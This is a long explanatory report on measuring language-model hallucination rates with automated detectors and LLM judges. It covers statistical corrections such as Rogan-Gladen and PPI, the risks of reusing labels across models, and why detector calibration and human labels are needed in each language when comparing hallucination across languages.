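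Outputs don't all need the same chance of being labelled, as long as researchers record those chances. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts labelled 100 of 300 claims to estimate how many errors an automatic checker had missed. They labelled all 11 claims that a second judge had disputed and 89 chosen at random from the rest. The disputed claims made up 11% of the labels but under 4% of the claims, so treating all 100 as one random sample would have overstated the miss rate about threefold. The researchers avoided this by weighting each group by its share of the 300 claims. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions of PPI that label more of the outputs the detector is unsure about, then adjust for the uneven selection.

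### Reusing labels for another model

Because Rogan-Gladen works when the true rate changes, a company might label one model's outputs and reuse the detector's error rates for every later model. This saves a lot of labeling, but the detector may be less accurate on some models' outputs than on others'. If the example detector's specificity is 85% on a new model instead of 90%, it flags 21.5% of that model's outputs, and the old correction gives an estimated rate of 16% when the true rate is 10%.

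*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this shortcut on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The small models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and two larger models judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer. According to the answer key, Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, so Gemma led by 4.8 points. The table shows estimates of that lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

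| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge scores | Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's labels for both | PPI++, with labels for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
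| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

In biology, the corrected scores put the wrong model ahead by a wide margin, and the intervals excluded the truth. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so applying Qwen's figure to Gemma counts many of Gemma's correct answers as errors. When the same judge error rates are applied to both models, the correction divides the raw gap between them by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This was about 0.38 for Mistral Large on Qwen's answers, so the correction widened the gap from −12.7 to −33.

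With separate labels for each model, Rogan-Gladen no longer gave the confident wrong answer, but its interval for biology with Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at about three times its true size.

Fiedler recommends checking sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model before reusing labels. In biology this would have clearly shown a problem, since with Mistral Large the value was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In maths the difference between the models was small enough to be chance, yet reusing labels still wrongly put Qwen ahead. Passing the check therefore doesn't make reuse safe, especially when two models are nearly tied. The check also requires some labels from every model, so it adds back part of the labelling work that reuse avoids.

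These judges were weak, partly because they saw the reasoning without the final answer, so a better detector should produce smaller errors. But the problem could arise whenever the outputs change, for example when researchers apply English calibration labels to another language.

### Corrected rates below zero

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and counted a recommendation as hallucinated if it wasn't in the relevant catalogue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the judge, comparing each title with eight similar catalogue entries. Ravikumar labelled 201 recommendations by hand to measure the judge's errors.

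For Amazon's toys, the raw hallucination rates ranged from 49.3% to 61.0%, depending on the model, and the Rogan-Gladen correction widened the range to 44.4% to 65.4%. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the raw rates ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%, and the correction made three of the four rates negative, which is impossible for a true rate.

Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled films that were missing from the catalogue, too few to estimate specificity. (Ravikumar treats being in the catalogue as the positive result, so "specificity" here is the judge's sensitivity to hallucinations.) The published figures point to a second cause. The judge's only mistake on the 43 labelled MovieLens items was to reject one of the 40 films in the catalogue, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. Three of the four models had raw rates below that, so subtracting it from theirs gives a negative number. But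 one mistake in 40 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 13%, so there were far too few labels to correct a rate of 1% or 2%.

Setting the negative rates to zero would hide the problem by suggesting that three models never invented a film. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result and also used the human labels to give an estimate and interval for each catalogue. For MovieLens, the estimate was 1.2%, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.2%.

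### What people still have to supply

The detector's 18,833 verdicts in that audit cost about $12. The quality of the result depended much more on the 201 human labels and the rules for assigning them than on those verdicts.

Someone first has to decide what counts as a match. A common rule for comparing titles accepts any recommendation that contains all the words of some catalogue entry. When Ravikumar ran this rule over the whole Amazon catalogue, it implied a hallucination rate of about 6%, while the human labels implied 51%. No statistical correction can settle which definition is right. Corrections also treat the human labels as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that disagreements between annotators have already been settled. A corrected detector therefore estimates whichever rate the protocol's rule for disputed answers produces. Ravikumar was the only annotator, so nobody knows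 how much a second person would have disagreed.

The labels also need to be independent of the detector. In Ravikumar's first round, the matching program that the labels were supposed to test also supplied the catalogue entries shown to the annotator. If the program failed to find an entry, the annotator couldn't find it either, so the program appeared to recognise every item that was really in the catalogue. Ravikumar discarded those labels. In the final round, the form still displayed the judge's verdict, which could have influenced the labels. A protocol can prevent this by hiding the verdict until the annotator has finished.

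A protocol also fixes the number of human labels, which researchers can calculate in advance. To measure a rate of 10% to within 2 points without a detector, people would have to label about 860 random outputs. With PPI++, they would still have to label about 590, even if the example detector could score an unlimited number of outputs.

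## Do hallucination rates differ between languages?

Few research teams can pay for hundreds of human labels in every language, so comparisons between languages rely heavily on detectors. Two such comparisons reached opposite conclusions. Ul Islam and colleagues estimated rates in 30 languages and found no link between a language's rate and how much text it has online. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) covered four languages and found higher rates in Danish and especially Icelandic than in English and German. It treats Danish and Icelandic as low-resource languages, meaning they have relatively little digital text for training models and checking facts.

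### How the two teams got their rates

Ul Islam and colleagues wanted to know how often models hallucinate when people ask them open questions. They worked in four steps:

1. They chose random articles from each language's Wikipedia, skipping short ones and ones that few people had edited. GPT-4 read the text before the first heading and wrote two questions about it. This produced 51,133 questions, from 367 in Hindi to 1,998 in Polish.
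2. Eleven open models with up to 9 billion parameters answered the questions from memory.
3. Their detector, trained on machine-translated examples, read each answer next to the Wikipedia text and marked every token as hallucinated or not.
4. The team measured the detector's precision and recall in each language, using answers in which GPT-4 had inserted errors on request. They then used these two figures to turn the number of flagged tokens into a rate.

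To check parts of this process, human annotators labelled the GPT-4 texts in five languages, and the researchers confirmed that the Wikipedia text contained the answers to 98% of the questions they sampled.

The average hallucination rate across languages was between 7% and 12% of tokens, depending on the model. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. A language's rate was not correlated with its number of Wikipedia articles or its share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages.

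Thoresen and Smart tested whether models stick to a text in front of them:

1. They started from MultiWikiQA, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage.
2. GPT-5-mini rewrote the correct answers to include wrong facts, dates or numbers, most of them subtle.
3. For each language, the researchers trained a small classifier on the correct and the altered answers.
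4. Five models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters read the passages and answered 1,000 test questions per language. The classifier marked the hallucinated tokens in their answers.

Unlike the other team, they reported the flagged shares without correcting for the detector's mistakes, and they had no human labels. Here are the results for their smallest and largest models:

| Model and unit | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
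|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, tokens | 3% | 9% | 17% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, answers | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, tokens | 2% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B, answers | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

### Tokens, answers and length

The 60% for Icelandic is a share of answers, while the 16.81% for Hebrew is a share of tokens, so the two figures aren't comparable. But the choice of unit doesn't explain why the teams disagree. The smallest model's rate is 12 times as high in Icelandic as in English when measured by token, and about 9 times as high when measured by answer.

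Answer length can still distort comparisons between languages. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in the languages they are better at. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are wrong in both Spanish and Sindhi, but it makes ten claims per answer in Spanish and four in Sindhi. If errors are independent, about 40% of the Spanish answers and 19% of the Sindhi ones will contain an error. Scoring whole answers would make the model look about twice as unreliable in Spanish. Measuring errors per claim or per token avoids this.

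Even token rates mean different things in the two studies. Cogito-Qwen-32B, another of the models that Thoresen and Smart tested, had a hallucination rate of 18% in Icelandic both by token and by answer. This suggests that when the classifier flagged an answer, it usually flagged nearly all of it, as expected if the answer is just a name or a date. A wrong year might be 1% of the tokens in a 100-token answer to an open question, but it is 100% of them in a reading test where the year is the whole answer.

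Thoresen and Smart also suspect that the way models split words into tokens raises hallucination rates in low-resource languages. Models tend to break unfamiliar words into more pieces, so the same sentence has more tokens in Icelandic than in English. But if every word splits into twice as many pieces, the hallucinated tokens and the total both double, and the token rate stays the same. The rate rises only if hallucinated words split more than other words, which is possible for rare names.

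Splitting text into more tokens should have a larger effect on the per-answer rate, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each non-hallucinated token, independently of the others, it will flag about 10% of 10-token answers without hallucinations and 18% of 20-token ones.

### Memory, reading and the choice of languages

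The models answered from memory in one study and from a passage in the other. These are different skills, and a lack of training text might harm reading more than recall. A model that reads Icelandic badly will make mistakes even when the passage contains the answer.

However, other evidence suggests that recall also gets worse. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o on single facts without supplying any text, and reports wrong answers in 22.4% of cases for the best-resourced tier of languages, 35.7% for the middle tier and 44.1% for the least-resourced tier. These rates exclude refusals. GPT-4o is an old model, but it is larger than the models that ul Islam and colleagues tested, so a lack of capability probably doesn't explain the different results.

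Another possible reason is that a model has some choice over what to include in a long answer. In a language it handles poorly, it can keep to a few safe statements, but when asked for a single date, it can only answer or refuse.

The choice of reference text may also have hidden a difference between languages. Ul Islam and colleagues used only the opening section of each article, so the detector could flag true details that appear only later in the article. Models that write longer answers in well-resourced languages have more chances to include such details, which would raise the measured rates there. But they found almost no correlation between answer length and hallucination rate across languages (r = −0.05), so this effect was probably not large.

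German is also the only language that both teams studied, since the set of 30 doesn't include English, Danish or Icelandic. Ul Islam and colleagues had wanted to cover more language families, but left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, among others, because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too badly to produce test data. Models may well hallucinate most in those languages. The lack of a correlation therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well.

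Four languages are also very few for a general claim about how the amount of training text affects hallucination rates. If it had no effect and the four languages came out in random order, Danish and Icelandic would still have the two highest rates one time in six. All five models show the same pattern, but the same four classifiers scored all of them, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than five independently scored models would provide.

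### Could the Icelandic result come from false alarms?

Thoresen and Smart warn that their classifiers may produce more false alarms in low-resource languages. They give test scores only for Danish and German, where the classifiers were correct about 90% of the time, so readers can't tell from the published scores how well the Icelandic classifier works.

The results limit how high the classifier's false-alarm rate can be. The classifier flagged 15% of the tokens from Cogito-Llama-70B. In the worst case, that model didn't hallucinate at all and every flag was wrong, for a false-alarm rate of 15%. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 15% of the non-hallucinated tokens from Qwen3-0.6B and caught every hallucination, the 36% of tokens it flagged would imply a true hallucination rate of (0.36 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 25%. The true rate would be higher if the classifier missed some hallucinations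 or raised fewer false alarms.

The classifier's false alarms could account for the largest model's entire hallucination rate in Icelandic, but probably not for the smallest model's. The main doubt is whether the classifier makes the same mistakes on both models' text. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, may write such poor Icelandic that the classifier flags clumsy wording as well as false content.

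The comparison between Danish and German is more reliable, because the two classifiers had nearly identical scores. All five models had higher token-level hallucination rates in Danish, by 2 to 8 percentage points. This is decent evidence of a real difference, although the classifiers were scored on errors that GPT-5-mini inserted and may do worse on errors that models make by themselves.

### Testing the formula

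Ul Islam and colleagues did correct for their detector's mistakes, using this formula:

rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying the number of flagged tokens by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds the hallucinated tokens that the detector missed. This gives the right answer if precision and recall are the same for the models' answers as for the test texts. Recall may be the same, but precision depends on how common hallucinations are. The test texts contained errors deliberately inserted with GPT-4, and ordinary answers probably contain far fewer.

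Suppose the detector has a sensitivity (recall) of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Hallucinated tokens make up 30% of the test texts but only 5% of the models' real answers. For every 1,000 tokens, the detector would produce these results:

| | Test texts | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated tokens | 300 | 50 |
| Hallucinated tokens flagged | 210 | 35 |
| Sound tokens flagged | 35 | 47.5 |
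| Precision | 86% | 42% |

The formula gives 0.857 × 82.5 / (0.70 × 1,000), or about 10%, with the precision from the test texts. This is double the true rate of 5%, which the formula gives with the precision for real answers.

Across languages, the detector's precision on GPT-4's labels averaged 88% and its recall averaged 76%. If we assume that 30% of the tokens in those texts were hallucinated, these figures imply a specificity of about 96%.

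The size of the bias changes with the true rate:

| True rate | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 14.1% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

The formula makes differences between languages look smaller. If a model hallucinates 2% of its tokens in one language and 10% in another, the estimates are 7.7% and 14.1%, so a fivefold difference looks less than twofold. This would make a real link between resources and hallucination harder to detect.

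The formula can also give different estimates for languages with the same true rate. Suppose the true rate is 5% in two languages and the detector's specificity is 95% in one and 98% in the other. The estimates are about 10% and 7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction from the previous section would give 5% for both, because it uses specificity instead of precision.

### The defence of the formula

Ul Islam and colleagues don't discuss this bias, but they defend using GPT-4's labels to measure the detector's precision and recall. They point out that the formula depends only on the ratio of the two, so the result doesn't change if both are too high by the same factor. To check the ratio, they calculated hallucination rates for three models in the five languages with human labels, first using precision and recall from GPT-4's labels and then from the human labels. The two sets of estimates had a correlation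 of 0.83.

They are right that only the ratio matters. It also has a simple meaning, because the correctly flagged tokens cancel out:

precision / recall = hallucinated tokens in the test texts / flagged tokens in the test texts

The formula therefore multiplies the flagged share of the real answers by a ratio from the test texts. This ratio, like precision, depends on how common hallucinations are. In the example, the test texts give a ratio of 300/245, or 1.22, but the correct ratio for the real answers is 50/82.5, or 0.61.

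The correlation of 0.83 can't reveal this problem, because the human annotators labelled the same kind of GPT-4 texts, with the same inserted errors. If those texts contain too many hallucinations, both sets of estimates are biased in the same way. Some correlation was also inevitable, since both sets start from the same counts of flagged tokens and differ only in the multiplier for each language.

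The published precision and recall give these multipliers:

| Language | With GPT-4's labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| German | 1.04 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 1.07 | 1.19 |

If the detector flagged 10% of tokens in both German and Turkish, the estimated rates would be nearly equal using GPT-4's labels, at 10.4% and 10.7%. Using the human labels, they would be 7.9% and 11.9%, so the Turkish rate would be about 50% higher. Even with a high overall correlation, the choice of labels can greatly change how particular languages compare, and the study's purpose was to compare languages.

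The team had only GPT-4's labels for the other 25 languages. The multiplier is about 1.2 for Sindhi and 2.5 for Hebrew, where the detector's recall was 33%. Dividing the published rates by these multipliers gives the share of tokens the detector flagged, roughly 4.9% in Sindhi and 6.7% in Hebrew. Most of the gap between the lowest and highest rates in the study therefore comes from the multipliers.

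A correction that large is justified if the detector misses two-thirds of the hallucinations in Hebrew, but nobody checked its Hebrew recall against human labels. If recall were 76%, the average across languages, and precision stayed the same, the estimate for Hebrew would be about 7% instead of 16.81%.

These problems make the finding of no correlation weak evidence that the rates are equal, but they don't show that low-resource languages have higher rates.

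### Current models

Both teams used small or medium-sized open models, and the companies behind the strongest models publish little about hallucination by language. Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on ECLeKTic, Google's set of factual questions in twelve languages. The model answered more questions correctly than any earlier Claude model, but the published result combines all twelve languages.

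Mythos Preview's overall error rate on this test was about 12%, but the rates for individual languages could differ widely. If each language had the same number of questions, the rate could be 12% in every language, or 4% in six of them and 20% in the other six. The section on factual hallucinations in Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) covers only AA-Omniscience, which is in English.

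The best recent evidence comparing languages measures reading comprehension rather than hallucination itself. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (Da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models read professional translations of the same 150 articles and answered the same questions in English. Only the language of the passage changed, so neither the difficulty of the questions nor the models' ability to write in each language could explain the differences between languages.

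The researchers scored the more complex questions by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.456 for English passages and about 0.08 lower for passages in the 16 target languages, a drop of 17%. The drop tended to be larger for languages with fewer resources (a rank correlation of −0.59 between resources and the size of the drop). Exceptions included Swahili, where the drop was smaller than in Portuguese.

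Portuguese served as a comparison because it has plenty of digital text. Its score was 0.061 below English, about four-fifths of the average drop for the 16 target languages. So most of the gap was between English and other languages in general, and much less of it was between Portuguese and languages with fewer resources.

The scoring method may explain some of English's advantage. A model that reads an English passage can copy its wording, which will often match the English reference answer, but a model that reads a Portuguese passage has to translate and may choose different words for the same correct answer. The largest gaps were in questions that require extracting or reorganising information from the text, where copying would help most.

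Human judgements suggest that the scoring doesn't fully explain the difference between languages. When judges compared two answers and had a preference, they chose the one from the higher-resource language 61.6% of the time. Their ratings of individual answers agreed poorly, so the direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size.

A low score also doesn't mean that the model hallucinated, since an answer can be incomplete without stating anything false. The experiment makes it likely that current models still read some languages less well than English, but how often they hallucinate in each language remains unknown.

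### What examples from one language can add

If a model invents a book in an Icelandic answer, the language may not be the cause, since the model might invent the same book in English. A tester can check by asking the same question many times in both languages. If the model invents a book in 12 of 20 Icelandic attempts and 1 of 20 English ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result applies only to that question, but researchers can then look for the same effect across a larger set of questions.

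Examples can also reveal errors that a detector's developers didn't plan for. Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini change facts, dates and numbers. In Icelandic, the ending of a noun often shows who did something and to whom, so a model that misreads an ending could reverse the roles in a story while getting every name and date right. An Icelandic speaker who reads some answers might notice this quickly, but a classifier trained without such errors could miss it.

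Reading a modest number of answers would also help settle the disagreement over rates. The Icelandic classifier flagged about 190 of Cogito-Llama-70B's 1,000 answers. The answers are short, so an Icelandic speaker could check all the flagged ones for false alarms in a little over six hours, at two minutes each.

Ul Islam and colleagues read 60 answers in German and Arabic from one of their models, Aya-23-8B. About 10% contained repeated words or sentences, and 5% were "I don't know" responses. Both can distort a per-token hallucination rate, because a false sentence that appears three times is counted three times, and an "I don't know" adds tokens that contain no claims. But German and Arabic are both well-resourced languages. Reading 60 answers in Sindhi, which had the lowest rate in the study, would show whether that rate comes from accurate answers or from answers that state very little.

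## What a detection method for many languages must do

In a language without human labels, nobody can tell whether a high hallucination count means models hallucinate more or the detector raises more false alarms. Several recent experiments help clarify what a method needs for its counts to be comparable across languages.

### Training labels in each language

A detector trained on English examples may fail in other languages. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested this with short factual questions, such as "What is the capital of Irion County?". They had GPT-4o-mini translate more than 7,000 English facts about capitals, countries and official languages into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered from memory, and an answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't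 contain the reference answer.

The researchers then trained small probes to predict from a model's internal signals which of its answers were wrong. They trained each probe on about 2,000 labelled answers per language. The table gives the results for capitals, averaged over the four models. The detector scores are AUROC times 100, so random guessing would score 50.

| Language | Models' correct answers | Detector trained in that language | Detector trained on all five languages | Detector trained only on English |
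|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 80 | 78 | 80 |
| German | 64% | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Hindi | 32% | 70 | 68 | 54 |
| Bengali | 28% | 71 | 71 | 56 |
| Urdu | 26% | 70 | 67 | 52 |

The detectors were little better than guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu when trained only on English, but training in each language recovered most of the lost performance.

Datta and colleagues emphasise that detectors' performance drops much less than the models' does. This is true, but the raw percentages overstate the difference. In Urdu, the models' accuracy dropped by about two-thirds and the detector's score by an eighth. A detector that guesses at random scores 50, not 0, so a fall from 80 to 70 removes a third of its advantage over guessing.

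The researchers think this is because a detector only chooses between two verdicts, whereas a model has to pick each token from a huge vocabulary. In line with this, one model's uncertainty about its next token was over five times as high in Urdu as in English, while a detector's uncertainty about its verdict hardly changed. Two other detectors, which compare repeated answers, need no training labels but did worse than the probes in every language.

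Labels in the language helped much less on multiple-choice questions. For science questions in Bengali, the detector scored 19% below its English score when trained on English and 17% below it when trained on all the languages. The detector may have had less to relearn because the probes read the model's signals at the first token of the answer, which in the multiple-choice test was supposed to be a letter from A to D in every language.

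Training on labels from several languages can also improve detection in each of them, including those with few labels. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built PsiloQA, a set of answers in 14 languages in which GPT-4o marked the hallucinated words. A classifier trained on all 14 languages did better in nearly every language than classifiers trained on one. In Basque, its average precision (a score for ranking hallucinated characters above sound ones) was 65, compared with 50 for a classifier trained only on Basque. The Basque classifier had around 2,000 examples and the joint one almost 64,000, so the amount of data may explain much of the gain.

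The underlying model also has to work well in the language. Rykov and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same 14-language data, one built on a multilingual model and the other on a model trained mostly on English text. Their average precisions were close in English (85 and 82) but far apart in Farsi (75 and 54).

### Calibration in each language

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated outputs above correct ones, not how many outputs it flags at a given threshold. A detector may have the same AUROC in two languages and still wrongly flag far more outputs in one of them, because the same threshold is stricter there. Evaluators therefore have to measure its sensitivity and specificity in every language.

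Suppose 10% of outputs are hallucinated in both English and a second language. In English, the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 17% of outputs. If its sensitivity is the same in the second language but its specificity is 80%, it flags 26% there. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the English error rates gives an estimate of 23%, more than twice the true rate. The same correction with the second language's own error rates gives 10%.

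The bias can also go the other way:

| Detector in the second language | Flagged share | Rate after the English correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in English | 17% | 10% |
| Specificity falls to 80% | 26% | 23% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 15% | 7% |
| Sensitivity falls to 63% and specificity to 86% | 19% | 13% |

The last row is based on *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026), which measured how detection changes between English and four South African languages: isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted matching facts from government web pages available in all five languages, then changed the same detail in both language versions, for instance by naming the wrong government department. Four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters then judged whether each statement was true.

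When a model caught an error in English, it missed the same error in the other language 21.7% of the time. When it accepted a true statement in English, it wrongly flagged the same statement in the other language 4.7% of the time. At these rates, the example detector would have a sensitivity of about 63% and a specificity of about 86% in the other language, ignoring cases where it did better there than in English.

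Researchers can't predict the direction of a detector's bias between languages without knowing roughly how common hallucinations are. Ralethe and Buys conclude that models are less sceptical in the South African languages, which fairly describes their test, where half of the statements were false. At a true hallucination rate of 50%, the detector flags 38% of outputs in these languages, compared with 45% in English. At a true rate of 10%, it flags more than it does in English, because sound outputs are nine times as common as hallucinated ones and the small rise in false alarms outweighs the large rise in misses.

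Labelling 200 random outputs in a language partly measures these error rates. If 10% of outputs are hallucinated, the sample will contain about 180 sound outputs and 20 hallucinated ones. If the true specificity is 80%, the estimate's margin of error is about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from 90%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the margin is about 18 points, so a fall to 70% would probably go unnoticed.

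The labels may also show that the detector isn't worth using in that language. When specificity drops from 90% to 80%, the squared correlation between the detector's verdicts and the human labels drops from 0.31 to 0.17. Arawjo advises against using a judge when this figure is below 0.2. With 200 human labels and 1,000 scored outputs, the best method of combining the labels and scores has a margin of 3.9 points, compared with 4.2 for the labels alone.

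### Checking judges against native speakers

An LLM judge needs no training labels, which makes it appealing for languages with few annotators. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges reach the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, parallel versions of questions, dialogues, translations and summaries in a total of 25 languages. They measured agreement between languages with kappa, treating each language as a separate annotator.

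Kappa averaged about 0.3 in the paper's summary and about 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts in its main results. Agreement with the English verdicts was usually highest for European languages such as Spanish and German. For maths answers in Telugu, one judge's verdicts matched its English ones no more often than expected by chance.

The judges were somewhat more consistent than these kappas suggest. Every answer in the test was a correct reference answer, so the judges accepted most of them, and kappa is low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers in a reading test and had a kappa of only 0.14, but these figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's results on maths are more worrying, because its verdicts matched only about 80% of the time.

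The test included no wrong answers, so it measured only specificity. GPT-4o's specificity was 92% on the reading test, 85% on maths and 66% on summaries. A judge that accepted every answer in every language would have scored perfectly without ever catching a hallucination, so consistency across languages is not evidence that a judge is right.

The same problem affects a detector that needs neither references nor training. In *Ask a Local*, Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that small models specialising in different languages assign to each word of an answer. The idea is that a Spanish model should assign a lower probability than the others to a false claim about a Spanish king. They tested the detector on Mu-SHROOM, a set of human-labelled answers in 14 languages, and measured the overlap between the words it marked and those the annotators marked. The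 overlap was around 0.3 in most languages, and on average no lower than in English, but marking every word also gives about 0.3. The detector's scores correlated weakly with the human labels, so they carried some information, but steady results across languages mean little when the overlap is that low.

Newer judges are better, at least on easier material. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, made half of the answers wrong, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 83% on questions about cause and effect and 95% on endings to short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85% and 92%.

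Fu and Lu also report kappas of only 0.18 to 0.44 for these two judges, which are too low to fit the accuracies. A judge that is right 94.6% of the time can give different verdicts in two languages on at most 10.8% of answers. With half of the answers wrong, its kappa should be at least 0.78, but the published figure is 0.29. One possible explanation is that Fu and Lu didn't always pair a question with the same answer in every language. The accuracies are safer to rely on and more useful for choosing a judge.

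A common remedy for unreliable judges is to let several of them vote. When Fu and Liu combined three open models, the vote usually beat the least consistent of the three, but it beat the most consistent one on only two of the five yes-or-no tests. Voting across languages can lower accuracy. In Fu and Lu's test, a small Qwen model answered 59% of cause-and-effect questions correctly, but 49% when it voted on several translations of each question. Fu and Lu got better results by showing the judge its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asking it to reconsider, which raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by two to three points.

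None of this replaces a comparison with people who speak the language, and many researchers skip that comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers in which a model judged outputs in a multilingual or low-resource setting:

| How the researchers checked the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against human or other trusted labels in at least one language | 23 |
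| Only for consistency | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

When researchers check a judge against human ratings in only one language, that language is often English. In one of the 23 papers, researchers built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another team used a judge in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as the truth. The survey also cites a study of GPT-4 in nine languages, which found that it tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. A judge with that bias would miss more hallucinations in those languages, where its scores are rarely checked against human ratings.

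The survey covers only papers in one archive of language research up to November 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained certain keywords, and practice may have improved since. But ten of the 33 papers relied only on OpenAI's GPT models, many of which are now obsolete, and even a well-checked judge has to be checked again when the model behind it changes.

### References that exist in the language

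Gaps in a reference source make true claims look fabricated. In a language with a small encyclopedia, many of those claims will be about local places and people.

If 5% of a chatbot's claims are about invented things, a reference that covers 95% of the real things will leave about 10% of all claims without support, while a reference that covers only 60% will leave about 43% without support.

Limiting the questions to what the encyclopedia covers avoids these false alarms. Ul Islam and colleagues did this by writing questions from existing Wikipedia articles, and so did Rykov and colleagues. But the resulting hallucination rate then covers only subjects that are in the encyclopedia, and Rykov and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers some languages, cultures and topics better than others. Such a test would leave out a Sindhi speaker's question about a local school or a village festival,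 and models probably have less information about those subjects too.

A detection method can also translate each claim into English and check it against English sources. If those sources cover half of what the local encyclopedia lacks, the unsupported share in the example drops from 43% to 24%. Ralethe and Buys have the best evidence that this kind of help works. They gave their judge models up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base that had already been carried over from English into the South African languages. The F1 score of Google's Gemma 3 rose from 86 to 91 in English and from 71 to 85 in Sepedi. Averaged over all models and languages, the gap to English shrank by 59%.

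They describe this as an upper limit, because the search for relevant facts was close to perfect. The result also favours English sources because all the test statements came from web pages with an English version, so the test included no purely local facts that English sources lack. Outside such a test, a search in English would find little about a district councillor or a regional singer, and a mistake in an English article would spread to every language. Translation also adds errors, especially in names.

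The safest approach is to search in both languages and keep "no support found" as a separate verdict. A native speaker can then check a random sample of the unsupported claims to estimate how many are true. If the speaker can confirm 88 of 100 sampled claims from local newspapers or official records, the raw count of unsupported claims mostly reflects a poor reference.

References help even strong judges. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes Central China Normal University's entry to the Mu-SHROOM competition, which used several language models with different roles to mark hallucinations in parallel. The team tested parts of the system separately and found that giving the models relevant knowledge was important, although the paper calls this test small.

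### Names and answers in the wrong language

Even a complete reference can contain mistranslated names. When Datta and colleagues tested translation programs, some turned the company name Future Shop into the Hindi for "shop of the future". A model that gave the company's real name would then not have matched the reference. One program also kept the "Rd" in "Kingston Rd" as two letters instead of writing the Hindi version of "Road".

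The team chose the best translator it found and had speakers of the languages check 600 translated questions and answers. About 90% were correct, and most of the mistakes were variant spellings of names. The team also checked the rule that an answer must contain the reference answer word for word. The rule's results matched human judgment more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages.

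These mistakes are too rare to explain the main result. In Bengali, 6% of the sampled translations about capitals were wrong, and the matching rule was wrong for at most about 12% of answers. Even if every mistake had counted against the models, they would explain less than 20 points of the 49-point gap between English and Bengali. But a labelling error of several points would make a comparison between two languages with rates of 8% and 12% unreliable. A detector therefore needs a list of accepted spellings for each name, or a native speaker who can recognise them.

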